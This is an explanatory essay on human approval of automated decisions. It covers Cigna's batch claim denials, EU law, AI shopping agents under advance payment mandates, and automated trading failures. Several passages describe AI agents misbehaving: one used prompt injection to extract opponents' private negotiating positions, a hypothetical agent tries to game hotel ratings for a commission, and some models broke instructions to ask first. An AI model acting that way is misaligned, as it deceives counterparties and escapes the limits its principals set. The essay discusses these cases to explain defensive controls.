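Many US states require a health insurer's doctors to review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. Regulators expect these doctors, called medical directors, to examine the patient's records, consult the insurer's policy and use their expertise.

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, 2023) describes a system used by the insurer Cigna called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. PxDx compares each test or treatment with a list of the conditions for which Cigna considers it acceptable. If the patient's condition is not on the list, the claim goes to a medical director for denial. Former employees said that doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. One doctor said that signing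 50 took about ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. The company sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

The savings depended on the doctors not reviewing the claims. An ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small bills without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If each denial had needed a $200 review, Cigna would have lost money by denying the claims.

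Cigna also expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against a PxDx denial. Even if every appeal succeeded, 95 per cent of the denials would stand, so a low number of reversals is weak evidence that the denials were right. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed against the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because no earlier record showed a deficiency. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

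### The company's answer

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx was designed to speed up payment for routine screenings and did not deny anyone care, because patients had already received the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by patients, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. According to Cigna, its doctors could review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and its letters told patients the reason and how to appeal.

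A more interesting defence is that experts had already used their judgement when they wrote the coverage policy. If they decided that a test is unnecessary for a given condition, a doctor who spends ten minutes on each claim may just reach the same answer more slowly. This is a reasonable argument for automating simple cases. But the insurer should then tell patients that it decided their claims by rule, because a doctor's signature suggests that someone considered whether the patient was an exception. The insurer should also take responsibility for the quality of the rule.

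A federal judge in California took a similar view in March 2025. Cigna argued that it had complied with its health plans because its doctors used the algorithm, Courthouse News reported. The judge refused to read the plans as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He allowed some patients to pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, but dismissed their main claim for benefits. He did not decide how the doctors worked, because at that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' account is true.

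The case is moving slowly. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August, the two sides proposed to continue arguing until March 2027 over whether the patients can sue as a class. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

State legislatures have moved faster. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed professional, not an AI tool, make any decision to deny care on medical grounds. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement, and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation, which would be hard to do at a rate of 50 denials in ten seconds.

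### What European law counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

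Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, a decision can still count as "solely" automated if a company just adds an employee who clicks "approve". The guidelines require meaningful oversight by somebody who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had scored her. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

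The same reasoning applies to AI agents that recommend a commitment for a person to approve. If the person almost always follows the recommendation, the agent has in effect made the decision. However, Article 22 protects individuals, so it would not help a company whose manager approves a bad supply contract without checking it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the final decision. Providers of "high-risk" AI must build it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules mostly require people to supervise the system rather than approve each action. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where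 two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agent that buys office supplies would generally fall outside both groups.

### Green's objections to human oversight

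Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies from around the world that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. In studies, they defer to bad advice, often override good advice, and are poor at telling the two apart. He also argues that the policies therefore do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and let the agency and the vendor shift the blame to the official at the end of the process. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency goes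 ahead.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price offer a partial defence in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They agree that lawmakers often add a person without thinking about what that person can do, but point out that catching errors is only one role. A person may also explain a decision, treat those affected with dignity, take responsibility, or slow the process down. They want the law to specify the person's role and provide what it requires.

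This answers Green's first objection better than his second. A manager who is bad at spotting hidden flaws in a contract can still decide whether the company wants to be bound by it. But Stephan could not explain the affidavits he signed or take responsibility for them in any useful sense, and his signature still reassured judges. Green's demand for evidence seems right whichever role the person plays.

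### What an auditor could check

For commitments by AI agents, the easiest evidence of review to collect is how long the approver spent on it. Software can record when an approver opened a request, which documents they looked at and when they decided. An auditor can also compare the workload with the working day. If a manager approves 200 contracts a day and a proper reading takes six minutes, the reviews would take 20 hours a day and require at least three people. Such a check would have exposed both Wells Fargo and, if the reported figures are right, Cigna. It is weaker evidence that a review took place, because it can't detect someone who leaves a contract open on the screen without reading it.

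Refusal rates become more informative if experts recheck a random sample of what the reviewer approved. Suppose a manager receives 10,000 proposed commitments, correctly refuses 100 and approves the rest. If experts find that 5 per cent of the sampled approvals were bad, the manager probably approved about 495 bad commitments and caught roughly 17 per cent of all the bad ones. The auditor must also count the right kind of refusal. Cigna's doctors were approving denials, so the auditor would need to count how often they overruled PxDx. ProPublica could not find out how many flagged claims the doctors had paid.

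Planted test cases measure the catch rate directly, but a few are not enough for a precise estimate. A reviewer who stops 16 of 20 planted bad contracts scores 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. Pooling results across a department gives a more precise estimate. Somebody outside the department should plant the cases and receive the results, because Wells Fargo's managers shut down the one test that would have embarrassed them.

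Personal liability did not stop the robo-signers, though it looks like the strongest incentive to read before signing. Lying in an affidavit is perjury, but they signed hundreds a day, presumably because hardly anyone expected a prosecution. Punishing only the signer can also protect whoever set the workload. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. American prosecutors did reach one executive, Lorraine Brown, the former president of the document company DocX. She was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013 for a scheme in which her staff signed mortgage documents in other people's names. For AI commitments, the record of each approval could name the manager who set the approver's workload, so that both answer for a contract that nobody had time to read.

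## Buying and selling by AI agents: approval each time, limits signed in advance, or neither

A company could let its AI agents make deals without asking anyone, instead of paying people to read what they sign. Anthropic tried this with its own staff in December 2025. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, such as a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, without any employee approving them.

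### A market without approval

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The market ran in a channel of the company's chat program. Software picked agents in random order, and each could then post an item, make an offer or close a deal. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should work this way in the real world.

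Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, and only one led to real exchanges. In that copy and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the remaining two, each employee had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees learned only at the end which market was real and how the four differed.

Opus, the stronger model, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These gaps were 12 or 13 per cent of the mean price, which was about $20. In one case, the same owner sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku. Employees in the real market each sold about 2.7 items and bought about 2.7, so having the weaker agent would have cost a typical employee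 roughly $14. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users.

Employees' instructions to their agents made less difference than the model. Employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively were no more likely to sell and paid no less when buying. They sold at higher prices, but almost entirely because they had asked for more to begin with.

### Bad deals that look fair

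Afterwards, Anthropic asked the employees to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked Opus's results higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher. That split could easily arise by chance, but it might also reflect a weak ability to tell the difference.

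Requiring approval doesn't prevent a worse deal if the approver can't recognise it. If the bike's owner had been asked to approve the sale at $38, the price would have seemed plausible for a ten-year-old bike that needs repair. The owner could not have known that a better agent could get $65 from the same buyer. The employees in the survey had more information than an approver would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they answered.

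The survey may understate what an approver could do, because a seller can think $38 is fair and still hold out for more. Most of the gaps were also only a few dollars, which people may not bother to notice. A professional buyer with recent market prices would probably do better. A company that wants its approvers to catch poor prices could show them competing quotes, or have a second agent negotiate the same deal in a simulation and show them both results.

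Approval would have easily prevented other mistakes. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard without knowing that he already owned an identical one, and he would have caught the duplicate immediately. Judging a price is harder because it requires knowledge that both the approver and the agent may lack.

The market was also slow and small enough for people to approve every deal. With two parties to each deal, 186 deals would have needed 372 approvals, or about five per employee over the week. But people might not mind going without this step. In the survey, 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like this one. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading household items with colleagues, so they had less reason to worry than most customers would.

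### Bigger experiments and real suppliers

PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that tested which kinds of agent negotiate well. It ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents from over 40 countries. Warm agents consistently did better than ruthless ones, and opponents routinely walked away from one agent that aimed only to win. Another successful agent used prompt injection: it slipped instructions into its messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing their private negotiating positions. An approver who saw only the final terms would probably miss this, because the price would still be within the buyer's limit.

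Large companies already use AI negotiators with their suppliers. PYMNTS names Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone, and describes the resulting terms as binding. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) describes an early pilot with 89 suppliers in Canada. The software reached agreement with 64 per cent of them, against a target of 20 per cent. Negotiations took 11 days on average and saved Walmart 1.5 per cent.

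A manager can still sign a contract that software has negotiated, so binding terms can have human approval. Negotiations as slow as Walmart's would leave time for this, since an extra day for approval would lengthen an 11-day negotiation by only 9 per cent. The number of contracts is a bigger obstacle. If a company makes 2,000 small supply contracts a year and each takes half an hour to read, reading them all would take 1,000 hours, more than half of a full-time job. The company may not think this worthwhile to check savings of 1.5 per cent.

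A person can avoid most of this work by signing an advance mandate, which sets limits within which an agent may commit without asking again. For example, a manager might authorise an agent to renew any cleaning contract at up to 2 per cent above last year's price.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, a set of technical rules that let shops, banks and payment companies check what a person has authorised an AI agent to buy. According to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026), Google's donation of AP2 to the FIDO Alliance became public on 28 April 2026. The alliance is an industry association best known for its standards for passwordless login.

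Version 0.2 of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) added support for payments that an agent makes while the person is absent. Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale, which leaves no time for approval.

In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a person has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides each purchase between two of them:

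- A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy. The seller checks it.
- A payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and from which card or account. The provider of the buyer's digital wallet checks it, as do the companies that process the payment.

Both kinds of mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not found yet, while a closed mandate authorises one particular purchase at one price. A closed payment mandate contains a digital fingerprint of the seller's final offer, so a thief can't use the mandate to pay for something else.

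When the person is present, they approve each purchase themselves. The agent fills a basket and the seller signs a final offer. The offer then appears on a "trusted surface", a screen, perhaps in a banking app, that runs on ordinary code with no language model. Once the person confirms, for example with a fingerprint, the trusted surface signs the closed mandates.

When the person will not be present, they approve open mandates instead. When the agent later finds something to buy, it signs the closed mandates with its own digital key. It must present both the open and the closed mandates so that the seller and the wallet provider can check the purchase against the limits. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, notes that payment systems normally assume the buyer is at the checkout. With an agent, consent may come well before the purchase.

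### A flight for less than €300

Suppose Maria wants to fly to a conference in Lisbon and would take any of three flights. They all cost more than €300 on Monday, so she asks her agent to buy a seat if one gets cheaper. The table follows the order of steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, with invented times and prices.

| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | Agent | Drafts an open checkout mandate for one seat on any of the three flights, and an open payment mandate for up to €299.99 from Maria's credit card to the airline. Both expire on Friday. |
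| Monday, 09:02 | Maria | Reads the limits on the trusted surface and approves them with her fingerprint. |
| Monday, 09:02 | Trusted surface | Signs both open mandates and names the agent's key in them, so that no other agent can use them. |
| Thursday, 03:12 | Airline | Cuts one fare to €289 and signs an offer at that price. |
| Thursday, 03:12 | Agent | Signs closed checkout and payment mandates for that flight at €289. |
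| Thursday, 03:12 | Wallet provider | Checks the payment against Maria's limits and issues a one-off payment code. |
| Thursday, 03:12 | Airline and its payment processor | Check the mandates, take the money and return signed receipts. |

Maria approved the purchase almost three days before it happened and was asleep when her agent made it. If the agent had needed to ask her on Thursday, and the fare had lasted only 20 minutes, she would have missed it. The mandate removes the approval delay because she decides before anyone is waiting for her answer. A freight broker could do the same by signing limits on price, route and delivery date each morning. Its agent would then accept contracts as quickly as a rival that had dropped human review.

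If the airline can't tell whether the offer meets one of her conditions, it can still return an error and require her to come back and approve the final purchase. This might happen often with unusual requests. AP2's standard checkout limits are lists of acceptable sellers and acceptable items, so "a quiet hotel near the venue" does not fit. Companies can define new kinds of limit, but a seller that does not recognise one must treat the purchase as failing it.

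AP2 requires sellers and wallet providers to run their checks in ordinary code, so enforcement doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, so it treats every AI agent as a possible attacker. AP2 also works with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI agents. Under UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, once both sides have agreed to use mandates, the seller must refuse any purchase without one. This is much stronger than telling an agent to ask first, an instruction that the models in Liu's negotiations sometimes broke.

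### How much a simple limit can do

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a Washington Post article about an AI agent that spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A $10 price limit would have stopped the purchase without anyone having to watch the agent.

Limits are particularly good at preventing rare, expensive mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agent makes 1,000 purchases of about €100 each. One loses €5,000 and nine others lose €20 each, for a total of €5,180. A reviewer who checks every purchase and stops 60 per cent of the bad ones, whatever their size, would reduce the loss to €2,072 on average. A mandate that allows at most €150 per purchase would reduce it to at most €330, of which €180 comes from the nine small overpayments that the limit would not stop.

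The reviewer in this example also has to read 1,000 requests, whereas a manager reads the mandate once and is more likely to give it proper attention. Claude Code's users similarly seemed to think harder about whole plans than about single commands. But carelessly approving a mandate does more damage than carelessly approving a single request, because one signature covers every purchase that follows.

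### What the limits leave open

Maria might set her ceiling at €600 to make sure of getting a seat. The agent could buy a €590 flight on her list even if another costs €250, and every check would pass. AP2 prevents the agent from going outside the limits, but not from choosing badly within them. Hidden instructions on a travel website could steer it to the expensive flight. People must therefore choose between tight limits, which may leave the agent unable to buy anything, and loose ones, which let it waste more money.

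A loose ceiling is also dangerous if the seller learns of it. AP2 gives some protection, because the agent presents its mandates only after the seller has signed a price, and the ceiling is in the payment mandate, which the seller does not normally receive. But the agent might reveal the ceiling while negotiating, and a seller that processes its own payments could see it afterwards and remember it for next time.

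Circumstances may change after the person signs. If the organisers cancel the conference on Wednesday, the agent may still buy a non-refundable ticket on Thursday. Maria could not have prevented this with a condition such as "only if I still want to go", because the airline cannot check it. A person who approves each purchase applies that condition without having to plan for it, and this is probably the most important thing lost with an advance mandate.

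Short mandates reduce this risk, and AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. If Maria's plans have a 2 per cent chance of changing each day, the chance that they change is about 8 per cent over four days and 45 per cent over 30. But a short mandate may expire before the price falls, and then she has to sign again.

She could also try to cancel the mandate once she hears that the conference is off. AP2 recommends that shopping agents let people see and manage their active mandates, but it has no procedure of its own for telling sellers when one is cancelled. A seller checks the signatures, the limits and the expiry date, and a cancelled mandate could pass all three checks. Maria therefore has to reach her agent before it buys, and the agent has to obey. If an attacker controls the agent, she may have to block her card. A shared register of cancelled mandates,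 like banks' lists of stolen cards, would solve most of this problem if sellers checked it before every sale.

Small purchases can add up to a large sum. An open mandate normally covers a single purchase, but the person can allow repeats. A mandate for up to €40 a day permits €14,600 of spending in a year, which may surprise someone who thought of it as a €40 limit. AP2 lets people add a total budget, and a budget of €1,000 would stop the agent after 25 purchases of €40. But each budget covers only one mandate. Someone who has signed twenty mandates with a budget of €200 each has authorised €4,000, and no single seller can see the total.

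The bank that issued a customer's card might be able to warn them when their mandates add up to more than they can afford, if it knew what they had authorised. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported that EMVCo, the body behind the technical standards for chip cards, was developing a way for companies involved in a card payment to find this out. Securities brokers already apply overall limits of this kind to automated orders.

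### Limits enforced by proof

In October 2026, Ciliberto and colleagues proposed proof-carrying contracts, a stricter form of advance mandate. AP2 checks each purchase against a list of standard limits. Proof-carrying contracts can instead contain any condition the parties can state precisely, and the agent must prove that each action meets it.

In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000 in total, including fees, and may send the passport only to the consulate. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. A program called the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, and checks the agent's proofs.

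The agent in the example is not trustworthy. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the booking is allowed because the hotel has no rating yet. It requests a rating and gets a 5. When it asks again to try to get a higher one, it gets the same recorded answer. Later, an email tells it to send the passport to a stranger, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock doesn't need to determine whether the agent is greedy or has been tricked.

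This works well for limiting total spending. If the agent has already committed €1,800 of a €2,000 budget, it can't prove that a €210 booking stays within the limit, so the booking fails even though €210 is a reasonable price for a hotel. The family doesn't have to divide the budget between nights beforehand.

The other weaknesses of advance mandates remain. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides choose at the start, so a hotel with misleading photographs could get an 8 and the proof would still be valid. The example contract ends when the agency completes the job, the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass. If the family falls ill on the third day, it can cancel only if it included a clause for illness.

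Once the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family again. The family therefore can't refuse to pay for completed work, which gives a stranger's agent a good reason to accept the job, but the family also gives up its last chance to object. Ciliberto and colleagues think that requiring a person to approve every action would defeat much of the purpose of delegation. This seems right for hotel bookings but is less convincing for a one-time, irreversible action.

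### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Some agents will buy and sell without approval for each deal or limits signed in advance, as they did in Project Deal. The law in many places will still hold the people or companies they act for to those deals.

In the United States, the main rule is section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted. It allows two computer programs to form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. If Maria's agent and an airline's agent agree on a fare at 03:12, while everyone is asleep, neither side can get out of the contract for that reason alone. Other parts of contract law still apply, including the rules on fraud and mistake.

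If a company neglects to require human sign-off, the law therefore doesn't impose that requirement for it. The company should tell the other side that a manager has to approve the deal, as it would with other limits on a negotiator's authority, or build the requirement into the transaction, as AP2 does.

Under the same Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's program, such as ordering 10 tickets instead of one, can cancel if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase. This gives sellers a reason to display a confirmation page. But the rule covers the individual's own errors, so it may not help somebody whose agent ordered the 10 tickets.

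Sellers have trouble with their own software too. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured wrong prices his AI tools had quoted to customers. When Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, the airline instead argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument.

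Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a more extreme mistake in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and in April 2017 a fault cut its software off from outside market prices. B2C2, a trading firm, used a program that quoted a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, whenever it had too little market data. The exchange's software meanwhile forced some customers who had traded with borrowed money to buy ether at any available price. B2C2's program sold them about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin, when the ether's market value was about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

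Quoine argued that the customers' mistake about the price made the contracts void. Under Singapore law, this depended partly on whether B2C2 knew about the mistake. A program doesn't know anything in the relevant sense, so the majority of the court considered what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the moment of the trades. The majority found that he had not set the fallback price to exploit anyone's mistake. B2C2 won by four judges to one. The dissenting judge would have asked how a reasonable trader would react on learning of the trades, and concluded that such a trader would recognise a serious error at once.

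B2C2's program followed fixed rules, and its programmer had chosen the price himself. An AI agent built on a language model may agree to a price that nobody wrote down or anticipated, so asking what the programmer knew may not help. It is unclear whose knowledge a court would examine instead. The court could look at what the person who instructed the agent knew, but that person may have known only that the agent was shopping for a flight.

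The ruling may also discourage human review. A B2C2 employee asked to approve the sale at 250 times the market price would have realised that something was wrong. B2C2 would then have known about the mistake and might have lost the case. A firm whose agents sometimes profit from other people's errors could therefore be better off if nobody reviews deals before they bind.

The Model Law on Automated Contracting partly corrects this. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law completed it in 2024, and it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Like the American statute, it says that a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it, and it normally attributes a program's actions to whoever uses the program for that purpose. But it also says that a party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if it knew, or should have known, that the other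 party could not reasonably have expected that action. The "should have known" test would have made B2C2's ignorance a weaker defence.

A signed mandate can help settle such disputes by showing what the person authorised. If Maria's agent pays €289, she can't deny that she allowed up to €299.99, and the airline can't claim that she agreed to €400. Blycha and colleagues point out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action or whether the person who gave the permission was entitled to. An employee with access to the company's payment app might sign a mandate for €50,000 of equipment without any authority to spend that much. The signature would be genuine and every automatic check would pass, but a court might still have to decide whether the company is bound.

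## Automated trading: what replaced approval of each trade

Securities firms stopped having people approve each trade long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*). Computers now handle nearly all trades in the main markets, and a firm's programs can commit it to thousands of trades before any of its staff see one.

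Competition on speed was only one reason for the change. Computers also made trading much cheaper, mostly in the early years. But competition on speed is why a firm in the fastest kinds of trading can't bring back human approval on its own.

### Why being first pays

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to buy and sell, and earns the small gap between its two prices. Suppose one is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 each when news makes them worth £10.01 each. Anyone who buys all the shares at the old price gains £10 at the market maker's expense, so several firms rush to buy while the market maker rushes to cancel. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so even if all the firms see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment, one will be first and the others too late.

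Economists call this latency arbitrage. It requires no information that rivals lack, so firms compete by spending on speed. They build microwave links between cities and rent space for their computers next to the exchange's own.

These races used to be hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the losers' failed attempts. Aquilina and his co-authors obtained every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. They found that the average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a light, at least 20,000 times as long as that margin.

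Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and six firms won 82 per cent of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth a total of £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets. Market makers recover their losses from these races by offering everyone slightly worse prices. This costs an ordinary investor only about 42p on a £10,000 trade, but the cost matters to large funds.

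The other 78 per cent of trading happened outside races. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for ten years doesn't need to trade a millionth of a second before anyone else, though it may still use a program to place its orders.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because investors feared Greece would default on its debts. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies.

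Staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated what happened next. According to MarketWatch's summary of their joint report, *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), the company used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. In an earlier, similar sale, it had entered some orders by hand and used programs that took account of price, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the program sold all 75,000 in about 20 minutes.

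Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. If such trading doubles volume from 100,000 contracts a minute to 200,000, a target of 9 per cent of volume rises from 9,000 contracts a minute to 18,000, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

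The E-mini lost more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in it for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The second crisis was in individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped, as programmed, after the sudden price moves so that staff could work out whether the prices were real, how much the firms had lost, and whether the exchanges would cancel some of the trades. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could keep up with only a few shares. Many others withdrew from the market. With so few buyers left, some orders to sell "at the market price" were matched with placeholder bids of a cent, which market makers had posted only because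 the rules required them to post a bid. A few purchases went through at $100,000 a share.

Most prices had recovered by about 3:00. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, agreed to cancel every trade at a price 60 per cent or more away from the security's 2:40 price. If a share had cost $40 at 2:40, for example, they cancelled sales at $16 or less. The decision covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

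Cancelling trades rescued many small investors, but uncertainty about cancellations had also driven buyers away. Suppose a firm bought that share at $15 during the crash and sold it at $35 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase, the firm would have to buy another share at $40 to deliver what it had sold, and would lose $5 instead of gaining $20. The SEC approved clearer cancellation rules that September.

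Researchers and prosecutors also examined the role of other traders. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price ahead of slower traders. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with fraud and manipulation that included placing deceptive E-mini orders shortly before the crash.

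### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight had to update the software that split up customers' orders and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail what went wrong.

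A technician copied the new code to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The eighth server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. Knight had also moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough, and had never retested Power Peg after the move. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept buying and selling after it had filled them.

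In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders and more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight's staff could have prevented this. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, the staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

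Once the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

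Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The people watching the screen had to enforce it themselves, and they took 45 minutes to stop the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If they grew steadily, an automatic stop at $2 million would have taken effect within a second, when the loss was probably well under a million dollars.

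### Limits checked before every order

Knight had broken the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. The rule requires every broker with direct access to an exchange, an estimated 1,375 firms, to check orders automatically before they reach the market. The broker's system must reject an order that would take a customer or the firm over a financial limit, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like an accidental duplicate.

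The limits must cover orders sent as well as trades completed, because a fault can do a lot of damage before the trades complete. The SEC gives the hypothetical example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule also keeps small permissions from adding up to too large a sum, which advance mandates for AI shoppers can fail to do. A broker that gives a customer $1 million of credit across five exchanges may set a limit of $200,000 at each. Unless the broker tracks the customer's total, it cannot raise the limit at one exchange because credit is unused at another. This keeps the customer within the $1 million but sometimes blocks an order that the unused credit would have covered.

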